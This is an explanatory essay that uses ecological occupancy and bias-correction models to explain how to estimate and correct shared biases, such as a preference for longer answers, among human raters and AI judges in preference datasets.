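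In 2002, MacKenzie and colleagues proposed the occupancy model, which separates the probability that a species lives at a site from the probability that a visitor detects it there. Suppose a species lives at 600 of 1,000 sites, and each visit to an occupied site detects it half the time. An ecologist who visits every site three times misses the species at 12.5% (0.5³) of the occupied sites, and so finds it at 525 sites (52.5% of the total) instead of 600.

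| Detections in three visits | Number of sites |
|---|---|
| 0 | 475 |
| 1 | 225 |
| 2 | 225 |
| 3 | 75 |

These totals are enough to recover the 60%. If p is the detection probability, sites with two detections should be p/(1 − p) times as common as sites with one. The two groups are equally common here, so p is 0.5. At 87.5% of the sites where it lives, the species is therefore detected in at least one of three visits. Dividing the 525 sites with a record by 0.875 gives 600 occupied sites. The ecologist knows that the species lives at about 75 of the 475 sites without a record, but not which ones.

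In practice, software finds the values that make the records most probable. Ingram, Vukcevic and Golding (2022), in *Scaling multi-species occupancy models to large citizen science datasets*, give the likelihood, which for one species at one site is

L = ψ × ∏ pₖ^sₖ (1 − pₖ)^(1 − sₖ) + (1 − ψ) × ∏ (1 − sₖ)

Here ψ is the probability that the species occupies the site, pₖ is the probability of detecting it on visit k if it does, and sₖ is 1 if the visitor recorded it and 0 otherwise. The symbol ∏ means the product over all visits. The first part covers an occupied site, and the second covers an empty one and becomes zero once anyone records the species. In the example, a site with the history hit, miss, hit has a likelihood of 0.6 × 0.125 = 0.075, and a site with three misses has a likelihood of 0.075 + 0.4 = 0.475. The software multiplies the likelihoods of all sites and searches for the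 ψ and p that give the largest product. Occupancy can depend on variables such as climate, and detection on variables such as time of day.

Ingram and colleagues fitted a multi-species version of the model to 186,811 eBird lists from a single month. Allowing for missed birds made its range maps agree much better with expert-drawn maps. The adjusted maps matched the experts' about as well as maps based on the Breeding Bird Survey did.

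One visit per site is usually not enough. In the example, a single visit would detect the species at 30% of the sites, which could mean 60% occupancy with 50% detection or 30% occupancy with perfect detection. Some statisticians argue that one visit is enough if different variables affect occupancy and detection. Ahmed, Roth and colleagues (2024) review that dispute in *Spatial Clustering of Citizen Science Data Improves Downstream Species Distribution Models* and advise caution. A preference dataset with one vote per pair has the same weakness.

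### What repeated visits assume

The model assumes that a site stays either occupied or empty throughout the visits. Birdwatchers don't return to fixed sites on a schedule, so analysts have to decide which eBird lists count as visits to the same place. Ahmed and colleagues compared ten ways of grouping lists for 31 bird species in Oregon and got the best predictions from programs that group nearby lists, including some that also consider habitat similarity. Preference pairs meet the model's assumption more easily, because the text of an answer doesn't change between readings, although a rater's opinion may.

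The visits must also be independent after the analyst accounts for the variables that affect detection. A visitor who knows where a colleague saw the bird will look there first, which makes the species seem easier to detect than it is.

The basic model assumes that no records are false, so one misidentified bird makes an empty site count as occupied. Extensions add a probability of false detection, but then different sets of values can fit the same records equally well. A species that occupies 60% of sites, with a 50% chance of a true detection and a 10% chance of a false one, produces the same pattern of records as a species that occupies 40% of sites, with a 10% chance of a true detection and a 50% chance of a false one. The analyst can rule out the second version by assuming that true detections are more likely than false ones, or can have experts verify some of the records.

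*Modelling heterogeneity in the classification process in multi-species distribution models* (Adjei, O'Hara and colleagues, 2023) uses verified records to estimate a confusion matrix, a table of the probabilities that an observer reports one species as another. The model lets these probabilities vary with conditions such as the observer's experience. In simulations, this raised precision, the share of reports of a species that were correct, by 30%. It didn't improve predictions for real gull records, which contained too few mistakes to estimate how the error rates varied.

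### Two observers at once

Double-observer methods replace repeated visits with two people who search the same place independently. If one counts 60 birds, the other counts 50, and 30 of those are birds both saw, the second observer found half of the first observer's birds. If the second observer also found half of all the birds, there are 100. The estimate is the product of the two counts divided by the number of birds both observers saw.

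The estimate is too low if both observers miss the same birds. Suppose 50 of 100 birds sit in the open, where each observer sees 90% of them, and 50 hide in reeds, where each sees 10%. Each observer counts 50 birds, and about 41 of these are the same, so the estimate is 61. The counts overlap this much because both observers mostly see the birds in the open.

*Accounting for detection probability with overestimation by integrating double monitoring programs* (Vallecillo, Guillemain and colleagues, 2022) combines counts of ducks and coots from the air and from the ground at 40 wetland sites in the south of France over 44 years. Because the aerial observers and the ground methods changed at different times, the researchers could estimate how each change affected the counts. They couldn't estimate detection probability in absolute terms, so they set it to 0.5 for one pair of sites and measured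 the rest against that. Their finding that the raw counts were too low therefore depends partly on the choice of 0.5, but the estimated changes over time don't depend on it in the same way.

### A dispute over how far to trust the estimates

Welsh, Lindenmayer and Donnelly (2013), in *Fitting and Interpreting Occupancy Models*, fitted the model to records of two small Australian birds from woodland patches that observers had visited twice per survey. For the scarcer bird, the estimated occupancy swung between 0 and 1. They also objected that birds are easier to detect where they are abundant. In their calculations, a model that left this out could be about as biased as one that ignored missed birds. Nobody observes the true abundance, so an ecologist can't tell from the data whether the estimates have this bias. They concluded that ignoring missed detections can be better than correcting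 for them.

*Ignoring Imperfect Detection in Biological Surveys Is Dangerous* (Guillera-Arroita, Lahoz-Monfort and colleagues, 2014) replied with simulations. With 55 sites, two visits and a true occupancy of 40%, the occupancy model was typically off by about 22 percentage points, while a model that ignored missed detections was off by only 13. With 165 sites, both were off by about 10. But a species that has 80% occupancy and is harder to detect produces almost the same uncorrected estimate, which is far too low for that species. An ecologist who ignores missed detections can't tell these two cases apart, whereas the occupancy model at least reports a wide range of uncertainty.

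The reply also showed that Welsh and colleagues had used an extreme case to represent the effect of abundance. The species was almost impossible to detect at many of their simulated sites and almost certain to be detected at others. Even in this case, the occupancy model's typical error was 17 points, compared with 18 for the other approach. Guillera-Arroita and colleagues found that the two approaches are equally biased only when detection is impossible at some occupied sites and certain at the rest.

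The reply argues well for modelling detection when there are enough visits, but the extreme case matters most for raters. Suppose a species lives at 600 of 1,000 sites, and visitors always detect it at 300 of them and never at the other 300. After three visits to each site, the records show 300 sites with three detections and 700 with none. Fitting the occupancy model gives an estimate of perfect detection and 30% occupancy, and further visits only make that estimate look more certain.

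### Estimating raters' error rates

Dawid and Skene published the counterpart for labels in 1979. Their model assumes that each item has an unobserved true label and that each rater has their own confusion matrix. The occupancy model is the special case with two labels, present and absent, in which nobody reports "present" by mistake.

To fit the model, a program first estimates the true labels, usually by majority vote. It uses those labels to estimate each rater's error rates, then uses the error rates to recalculate the probability of each label, and repeats these two steps until the estimates stop changing. Suppose one rater is right 90% of the time and two others are each right 60% of the time. If the first chooses answer A and the others choose B, the odds in favour of A are 9 × (0.4/0.6)² = 4 to 1, so the model favours A over the majority's answer.

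The program can estimate accuracy without an answer key because accurate raters agree with each other more often. If two raters make independent errors and the better answer appears equally often in either position,

2 × (share of pairs on which they agree) − 1 = (2a − 1)(2b − 1)

where a and b are their accuracies. The 90% rater agrees with each of the others on 58% of pairs, and the other two agree with each other on 52%. These three figures determine the three accuracies, provided the raters do better than chance. If they were right only 10%, 40% and 40% of the time, they would agree exactly as often.

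Judges don't always differ enough, or err independently enough, for the Dawid-Skene model to improve on a simple majority vote. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) compared the two methods using nine language models as judges. Both got 92.7% on RewardBench. On three natural language inference datasets, the Dawid-Skene model scored between 1.3 points lower and 0.8 points higher than the majority. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, so no weighting of their votes could have recovered the right label. The study classed 22 of those items as ambiguous, so not all of them are clear errors.

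### When every rater makes the same mistake

Suppose three raters judge 1,000 pairs. On 800 of them, each rater independently picks the better answer 80% of the time. On the other 200, the longer answer is worse but looks more thorough, and all three raters pick it. Each rater's true accuracy is 64%, but any two raters agree on 74.4% of pairs, which implies an accuracy of 85% under the Dawid-Skene model. The model is also most confident about pairs on which all three agree, including those 200. Additional raters with the same habit will choose the longer answer on those pairs too.

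Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026), in *JABER*, prove a more general version for a developer who keeps asking new judges whether an existing label is right. In their model, the probability that a judge supports the label is

sigmoid(w) if the label is right and no bias is present

sigmoid(−w + d) if the label is wrong and a shared bias favours it

Here w measures how well judges can recognise the truth, and d measures the strength of the bias. If d is larger than w, most judges support the wrong label. A program that treats their votes as independent will assign that label a probability approaching 1 as the votes accumulate.

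If d is exactly 2w, the two probabilities are equal and no number of checks can distinguish the two cases. If w is 1.4, for example, judges support the label 80% of the time in either case. Suppose the developer starts with a 70% probability that the label is right and a 30% probability that the bias is present. If eight of ten judges support the label, a program that assumes independence calculates a probability of more than 99.9% that the label is right. A program that allows for the bias may calculate a probability above or below 84% at first, but its result settles at about 84% as the checks continue.

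In such cases, Yang and colleagues propose obtaining a different kind of evidence, such as a fresh label from another source. In simulations where shared bias made repeated checks unreliable, their full method cut the combined cost of errors and checks by an average of 4.65% compared with a version that tracked correctness and bias separately. The new source helps only if the bias affects it differently. The method also assumes that the strength of the bias is known, so a developer still has to measure it.

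Shared errors are common among AI judges. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges based on open models. For n judges with an average correlation ρ, the number of independent judges that would carry the same information is

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

which comes to about 3.5 for these ten. Even an unlimited number of judges with this correlation would never be worth more than 1/0.21, or about five, independent ones.

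More capable judges shared more of their errors. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from different companies and were 91% to 93% accurate on a set of preference pairs, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Together they were still more accurate than a larger mixed panel with more independent errors (93.3% against 91.5%), so a developer shouldn't choose judges for independence alone.

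A preference for longer answers can be one of the shared errors. *Judging the Judges* (2026) padded answers with filler and found that three of five language-model judges, two Google Gemini models and one Llama model, preferred the padded version, while a Claude model slightly preferred the original. A majority vote among those three would favour filler. Comparing their choices with the Claude model's would reveal the disagreement, but not which judge is right.

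Some newer methods try to separate quality from other shared influences on judges' scores. *CARE* (2026) includes influences such as verbosity in its statistical model, whereas the Dawid-Skene model assumes that judges' errors are independent. *VoirDire* (2026) proves that judges' outputs alone cannot identify which shared factor is quality, so it deliberately changes superficial features of the answers and gives less weight to whatever moves the scores. This improved accuracy by up to 5.3 points on yes-or-no and preference tasks, but the method covers only features that somebody has thought to change.

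### Combining casual records with a survey

Ecologists correct a shared bias by adding a small amount of data without that bias. In *Bias Correction in Species Distribution Models* (2014), Fithian, Elith and colleagues combined casual sightings of 36 eucalypt species in south-eastern Australia with a survey of which ones grew at each of 32,612 sites. They estimated that people were about 10,000 times more likely to record a tree near Sydney than one in the most rugged inland areas.

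Their model has two parts for each species k:

log(density of the species) = αₖ + βₖ × environment

log(share of trees that people report) = γₖ + δ × access

On the logarithmic scale, casual sightings depend on the sum of two parts, the density of trees and the number of observers, while the survey depends only on the density of trees. Suppose sightings of a tree fall by 1.0 on this scale for every 100 km from the coast. The climate also changes with distance from the coast, so the sightings alone can't be used to tell how much of the fall comes from fewer trees and how much from fewer observers. If the survey shows that the density of trees falls by only 0.2 over the same distance, the drop in observers accounts for the other 0.8.

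The survey can cover the map unevenly, because if most of its sites are near a city, it records more absences there as well as more presences.

The coefficient δ has no subscript because the model assumes that access affects the reporting of every species in the same proportion. Surveys of common trees can therefore correct the sightings of a rare one. For *Eucalyptus punctata*, which grows around Sydney, the model's predictions were as good without any survey data on that species as with all of it, because the survey data on the other 35 species were enough to estimate where people go.

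Fithian and colleagues found that this assumption did not hold exactly. After the correction, *E. punctata* still had too many sightings near the coast. But the combined model predicted well. With 1,000 survey sites for the species in question, it ranked a site with the species above one without it 90.5% of the time, averaged across the 23 species with enough data. The figure was 88.1% for the survey data alone and 89.6% for the target-group method, which uses no survey data.

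These tests treat the survey as correct, which is reasonable for eucalypts because they are hard to overlook. For a shy animal, surveyors and casual observers might miss the same individuals, and combining their records would not correct that error.

A large set of casual records can also outweigh the survey. *Joint analysis of structured and semi-structured community science data* (Schindler, Cunningham and colleagues, 2022) added eBird records to the Breeding Bird Survey for seven species. Estimates of relative abundance became more precise for six of them, and the model for the seventh worked only after a third dataset was added. Estimates of population trends became less precise for most species, and in some places a decline in the survey became an increase in the combined estimates. The study compared precision, so it doesn't show which trend was right.

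### Careful judgements as the survey

For preference data, the equivalent of a survey is a small set of careful judgements on pairs drawn at random from everything the ordinary raters saw. The judges need time to check claims and should not know which model wrote an answer or how the first raters voted. In the earlier example of 400 such pairs, ordinary raters chose the longer answer 62% of the time and experts 53%. On the Bradley-Terry scale, those shares are advantages of 0.49 and 0.12 for the longer answer. The difference of 0.37, with a standard error of about 0.10, is an estimate of the raters' habit of favouring longer answers.

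This supplies the figure that corrections for length otherwise lack. A developer can subtract 0.37 and keep the 0.12 that the experts consider deserved.

As with the eucalypts, the estimate carries over to other material only if the habit is about the same there. A survey of medical questions can correct votes on legal ones if raters overvalue length about equally in both. The developer can test this by surveying some questions of both kinds and estimating the habit separately for each.

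If each careful comparison takes seven minutes, as in the experiment with long answers to difficult questions, 400 of them take about 47 hours. At $100 an hour, they would cost less than $5,000, or about 1% of the half-million-dollar contract that Lambert describes.

The ordinary votes remain useful if they usually match the careful ones. To estimate how often the longer answer deserves to win, a developer can take its share of all the ordinary votes and add the average difference between careful and ordinary votes on the surveyed pairs. In the example, the two disagreed on 25% of pairs, so the corrected estimate has a standard error of 2.5 points, no better than using the 400 expert judgements alone. If they had disagreed on only 10%, the standard error would be 1.5 points, and matching it with expert judgements alone would take 2.7 times as many.

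Two studies use human judgements in this way to correct cheaper labels from AI judges. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) presents two training methods, DB-DPO and DIPO, that combine pairs labelled by people with pairs labelled by an AI judge. Both worked better than simply mixing the two kinds of label. *Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models* (2026) applies a similar correction to models that generate images. The method was competitive with training on human labels alone but used far fewer of them. The correction helped most where the AI labels differed most from people's.

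Both studies treat human preferences as the truth. Their methods can remove an AI judge's extra preference for long answers, but they will reproduce any such preference that humans have. To correct the human preference as well, the developer would need the more careful judgements described above.

Hossain and colleagues use a small trusted set to measure which errors AI judges share and to choose how to combine the judges' votes. They tried the procedure on eight datasets about factual accuracy, with 100 trusted examples for each, and it selected a plain majority vote every time. The trusted examples were still useful because they gave no reason to adopt a more complicated rule.

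### Choosing what the experts review

With random selection, experts spend some of their time on easy cases. Haucke, Harrell and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Review for AI-Assisted Biodiversity Surveys*, propose ACORN, a method that selects which machine labels an expert should check. A classifier scores each sound recording or day of camera-trap pictures for the presence of a species. ACORN treats a high score as evidence of presence, rather than as a firm label, and passes it to an occupancy model.

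For each unreviewed recording, the program then estimates how much the expert's answer would reduce uncertainty about the quantities the ecologist cares about, such as which sites the species occupies. The expert checks the most informative batch, the program updates the model, and the cycle repeats.

The researchers tested ACORN on datasets that experts had already labelled in full. They counted how many reviews it took to bring the occupancy estimates within an average of 10 percentage points (5 for camera traps) of estimates based on all the expert labels.

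| Median reviews per species | Random choice | Highest scores first | ACORN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound recordings, 50 bird species | 305 | 130 | 35 |
| Camera traps, 25 species | 375 | 125 | 50 |

For the sound recordings, Haucke and colleagues estimate that 10 hours of expert time per species could replace 217. But ACORN was slower at identifying which conditions affect detection, taking 45 reviews compared with 35 for reviewing the highest-scoring recordings.

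A developer could likewise send experts the preference pairs that would reveal most about how much raters favor length. But a program can only target the errors that its model allows for. A simple rule that selects pairs on which raters disagree would never select the 200 pairs in the earlier example, because all three raters agreed on the wrong answer. Some of the reviews should therefore stay random. About one in five pairs in a random sample will be of this kind, whether or not anyone suspects a problem.

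### What a survey of preferences could measure

A surveyor who overlooks a eucalypt has made a mistake because the tree is there, but there is no such fact to check a preference against. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes preference data as judgements on which reasonable people may disagree, made under particular instructions, in a cultural context and often under time pressure. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that standard RLHF nevertheless treats disagreement as noise around one fixed preference.

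Some of what raters judge is factual, such as whether a dose is correct or a program runs. On these questions, experts can do what the tree surveyors did, and their verdicts can show when ordinary raters are wrong.

For tone, detail and style, the developer has to decide which judgement should count. One reasonable choice is the preference of intended users who have read both answers in full and seen the results of a fact check. A survey can then measure how far quick votes differ from these considered votes. It cannot show that the considered votes are better, and for some requests they may not be. For example, someone who asks for a joke probably cares more about their first reaction than about their opinion after five minutes of study.

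The choice of judges should depend on what they are judging. Lawyers are the right people to check a contract, but their taste in prose may differ from their clients'. For matters of taste, a random sample of intended users is a better reference than a panel of experts. If those users are divided, the survey should report the split rather than a single winner.

A developer can also test whether the careful judges are a reliable reference. Agreement among them is not enough to show this, because they may share a habit. The developer could add pairs in which the longer answer contains a planted error and is otherwise no better than the shorter one. If the careful judges choose the longer answer as often as the hurried raters do, they are no better as a reference.
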